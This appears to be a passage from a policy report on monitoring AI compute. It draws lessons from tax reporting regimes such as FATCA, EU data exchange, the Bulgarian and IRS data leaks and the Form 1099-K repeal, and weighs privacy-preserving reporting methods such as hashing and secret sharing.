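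| Examined them | 12 | Five owed $39.7 million in tax and $80,000 in penalties |
| Referred them for examination but never examined them | 152 | No penalties |
| Sent a letter | 241 | 34 corrected their returns, adding $1.4 million in tax |

So people the IRS had already picked out had a 3 percent chance of being examined, far below the chance needed to make evasion unprofitable in the earlier example of the cook's wages.

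Some of the 405 may have owed nothing. Seven of the 12 examinations changed nothing, and banks had reported nearly $6 trillion for just three people, which is implausible. Even so, the examinations brought in an average of $3.3 million each. If the other 152 had brought in a tenth of that, the government would have collected about $50 million more.

The campaign's officials blamed limited resources, and their division lost 742 revenue agents in fiscal 2025. Tax Notes quotes Charles Rettig, then the IRS commissioner, as saying that when Congress adds reporting without funding, "you're just building a bigger haystack". But a lack of examiners doesn't explain the missing penalties, because IRS officials confirmed that they could charge the $10,000 without an examination. IRS managers replied that they have to weigh the facts of each case. They also describe FATCA as a source of data for many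 IRS teams, but they could not give TIGTA figures to support this.

FATCA may still deter people the IRS never contacts. American payers also withheld more than $4 billion from banks that refused to take part, about six times the $683 million the IRS had spent on FATCA by 2024.

### What European tax offices did with exchanged data

EU countries automatically send each other data on income and bank accounts. The European Court of Auditors' *Exchanging tax information in the EU* (2021) examined how Cyprus, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain used it. The auditors traced 150 items that these countries had received in 2016 and found that 45 had led to action on someone's tax. Officials had matched many of the others to a taxpayer and stored them, with no record of what happened next. Officials had used two of 50 reports on multinational companies.

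The auditors chose risky cases, so these shares may not be typical. That choice is less likely to explain why none of the five countries had ever penalised a bank for bad reporting, or why four kept no list of the banks that had to report. Without a list, those four couldn't tell when a report was missing.

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), tax offices used the data much more between 2018 and 2023, though not systematically, and could not match 5 to 15 percent of it. The Commission estimates the yearly cost at €604 million for businesses and €42 million for tax authorities, and the yearly benefit at €6.8 billion.

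About €5.6 billion of that benefit comes from the reports on multinationals, which officials had barely used when the auditors visited. Companies may have shifted less profit because they expected scrutiny, but the Commission also found that governments don't effectively track what they achieve with the data. The other €1.2 billion comes from data on income and bank accounts, and is still almost twice the cost of the whole system.

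### Who would read the compute reports

A compute authority would have far less to read than a tax authority. Suppose providers report monthly on 300 large customers. Spending two hours on each of the 3,600 reports would take 7,200 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs. If one report in 20 needs 80 hours of follow-up, that adds 14,400 hours, or eight jobs. These figures are invented, but they suggest that most of the staff should be investigators. The IRS narrowed its list to 405 people but had almost no staff to examine them.

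Export officials already have too few investigators. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had one export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia. A dozen people who understand both AI training and company accounts would also be expensive to hire, because AI companies also want them.

Catching typing errors early would save investigators some time. IRS's *Reporting requirements* describes a service that lets payment companies check a customer's taxpayer number against IRS records before they file. A compute authority could offer providers the same check on customers' identification numbers. It should also publish how many mismatches it found and how it settled them. The IRS rejected TIGTA's recommendation to measure what FATCA achieves, which leaves FATCA's supporters with little evidence to cite when someone proposes to end it.

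### Two leaks of tax data

The Global Forum assesses a country's data security before the country can receive bank data under the Common Reporting Standard, and again after the exchange has begun. Bulgaria was already receiving data when a hacker broke into its National Revenue Agency. On 15 July 2019 the media received a large amount of the stolen data, including bank data from other countries, according to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019). The breach exposed about 6 million people, and Bulgaria's data protection commission fined the agency €2.6 million, or about 43 cents per person affected, according to Enforcement Tracker's *National Revenue Agency*.

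The Global Forum immediately suspended data transfers to Bulgaria. Germany stopped exchanging income tax and VAT data with it, Tax Notes reported. Switzerland held back its 2018 account data until the Global Forum had approved Bulgaria's repairs, according to International Adviser's *Switzerland stops information exchange with Bulgaria*. Bulgaria also had to keep sending reports about multinationals while receiving none, as Diacron's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020) explains. These measures gave Bulgaria a strong reason to improve its security, but they could not recover the stolen data. The weak point was the office that stored the data. The OECD stressed that the hacker had not broken into the system that carries data between countries.

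The American leak came from someone with permission to see the data. Charles Littlejohn worked for the IRS contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, and prosecutors said he sought the job to get Donald Trump's tax returns. He gave Trump's returns to one news organisation and data on thousands of the wealthiest Americans to another. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld his five-year prison sentence, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *IRS consultant charged with leaking tax returns to two news outlets* (2023). CBS News reported that the Treasury cancelled its contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton.

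The IRS took years to work out whose data its contractor Charles Littlejohn had stolen. By May 2024, investigators had identified about 79,000 people and businesses. Six months later the count was about 406,000, more than four years after the thefts, according to TIGTA's *Thousands of Notifications to Taxpayers Affected by the Large-Scale Data Breach* (2025). About 12,200 of the letters warning the victims came back undelivered.

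There would be far fewer compute reports than tax returns to steal, but a leaked compute report could do more damage. Rivals could tell from a developer's monthly chip-hours when it had started a large training run and roughly how large the run was. If a customer is a defence ministry, a sudden increase in its compute use could reveal a military project. The risk of a leak grows with the number of governments that hold copies. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is about 10 percent with five governments and 33 percent with 20.

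### Reports that reveal less

An authority can't leak data it never receives, so one option is for providers to report only totals. Cedar Cloud, with 2,000 H100s in Finland, might report 1.4 million chip-hours for a month, 1.1 million of them for training. Officials could use the chip register to check that 2,000 chips can supply that many hours, and anyone who stole the report would learn little. But totals would hide the run that Elm Systems, the Canadian developer, split among three countries. They also give a customer less protection when it uses most of a provider's chips, because the total is then close to that customer's own usage. Statistical offices often withhold a figure for this reason when one or two firms account for most of it.

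Alternatively, Cedar could keep the detailed records and hand them over when officials ask. If every provider did this, a thief would have to break into each one separately. But as with the Chilean firms' books, officials would sometimes have to look at the records, and they would need to know which customer to ask about.

Cedar could also alter its records before handing them over. A hash would let officials detect this. Each month Cedar would add a random number to its records, run them through a public formula that turns any file into a string of, say, 64 characters, and send the authority only the string. The random number would keep anyone who stole the string from testing guesses about the contents. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string, so when officials later ask for the file, they can run the same formula and compare the results. A match would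 show that Cedar had not changed the records since that month, but inspectors would still have to visit to check that the records were true to begin with.

Cryptography can also add up a customer's use across providers without showing any office the separate figures. In a method called secret sharing, each provider splits its figure into random-looking parts and sends one part to each of three offices in different countries. For Elm, in millions of chip-hours:

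| | Office A | Office B | Office C | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar in Finland | 5.1 | −7.4 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Provider in Japan | −3.0 | 9.6 | −4.2 | 2.4 |
| Provider in Brazil | 8.3 | −1.7 | −2.6 | 4.0 |
| Sum | 10.4 | 0.5 | −1.3 | 9.6 |

Each office adds up its own column and shares only the sum. Together the three sums give Elm's true total of 9.6 million chip-hours. A hacker who broke into Office A would find three meaningless numbers. (Real systems use a kind of clock arithmetic so that the parts give away nothing at all.)

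The method cannot detect a false figure, and its sum is wrong if Elm rents under several names. The three offices could also reconstruct every figure if they all worked together. Officials would still need the underlying records to investigate a total above the limit. The best arrangement is therefore probably for providers to report totals openly, split their customers' figures among the offices, and keep hashed records that officials can request when a sum is too high. The mathematics is decades old and takes little computing power, but governments would have to agree on the offices and on one identification number for each customer.

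Providers could go further and use a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a number is below a limit without revealing the number. Such proofs are practical for simple statements about numbers, but proving what a whole training run did would take far more computation.

Armed forces would probably refuse even this. A government could exempt its military data centres and report only how many chips they hold, so that the register still adds up. But it could then hide a forbidden run by moving chips into the exempt sites, so rivals would want to limit their number.

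### Two reporting rules that Congress reversed

A US president ended ownership reporting for domestic companies and cancelled planned reporting on large training runs, both without a vote in Congress. In 2025 Congress reversed two tax reporting rules, including one on Form 1099-K, which payment companies use to report sellers' receipts.

| When | Reporting threshold for a seller's yearly receipts |
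|---|---|
| Before 2022 | More than $20,000 and more than 200 transactions |
| March 2021 | Congress lowers it to $600, starting in 2022 |
| December 2022 and November 2023 | The IRS postpones the change |
| November 2024 | The IRS plans $5,000 for 2024, $2,500 for 2025 and $600 from 2026 |
| July 2025 | Congress restores the old threshold, backdated to 2022 |

The platforms organised the opposition. Roll Call's *Coalition gears up for lame-duck push to shield online sellers* (2022) reports that eBay, Etsy, Airbnb, PayPal and others formed the Coalition for 1099-K Fairness, which spent $120,000 on lobbying in one quarter. The platforms would have had to send millions of forms, and feared that casual sellers would leave. On 22 December 2022 the coalition sent the Treasury a letter, *Delayed Threshold for IRS Form 1099-K Reporting* (2022), asking for a delay, and the IRS announced one the next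 day.

Supporters' best argument for the repeal concerned people who sell used furniture for less than they paid. They owe no tax but would have received a form suggesting that they might. Supporters also cited an official estimate that people earning under $200,000 would bear over 90 percent of the tax burden (House Ways and Means Committee, *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Eliminates Democrats’ Onerous IRS Reporting Requirement*, 2025). But roughly nine in ten American tax returns show less income than that, and the form created no new tax.

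The tax professor Caroline Bruckner told Roll Call that gig workers who get no tax form may miss the payments that qualify them for Social Security. Restoring the old reporting threshold will cost the government an estimated $8.9 billion over ten years, according to National Taxpayers Union's *Victory for Taxpayers*. Other taxpayers will bear that cost, but each person's share is too small to make them organise against it.

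The other reversal concerned decentralised crypto exchanges, on which people trade through software without first handing their assets to a company. In December 2024 the IRS required firms that run websites for accessing this software to report their users' sales from 2027. Three industry groups sued within days, arguing that these firms never hold users' assets and don't know who the users are. Congress repealed the rule with votes from both parties, at an estimated cost of $3.9 billion over ten years, and President Trump signed the repeal in April 2025. The procedure Congress used also bars the IRS from issuing a similar rule without a new law. Exchanges that do hold their customers' assets still have to report.

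### A few large reporting firms

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. European financial firms spend €550 million reporting bank accounts, but if 10,000 firms share that cost, each pays an average of €55,000, so few have much reason to lobby. If ten compute providers each spent $5 million a year on reporting, the total would be only $50 million, but each provider would have more reason to lobby because it would have more money at stake, as well as its customers' secrets.

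The largest providers would have other sources of influence. Governments buy cloud services from them and would need their engineers' help to write the rule. The providers might also support a rule that suits them, for instance one whose fixed costs would burden smaller competitors more.

The two repeals suggest how to write a more durable rule. A high threshold would exempt universities and small start-ups, whereas the low tax-reporting threshold would have covered people selling used furniture. Providers already list chip-hours and customers' names on their bills, so they could not easily object, as the crypto firms did, that they lack the information. They would have a much stronger case for that objection if a rule made them find out what each customer's model is for.

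The $600 threshold never took effect, so when Congress debated it in 2025, nobody could point to any tax it had raised. A compute authority could avoid this by starting with the few largest providers within months and publishing its first results before the next election. It could also pay the providers' costs, which would give them one less reason to lobby for repeal. If those costs were $50 million a year, they would be about the price of renting 10,000 H100s for 100 days.
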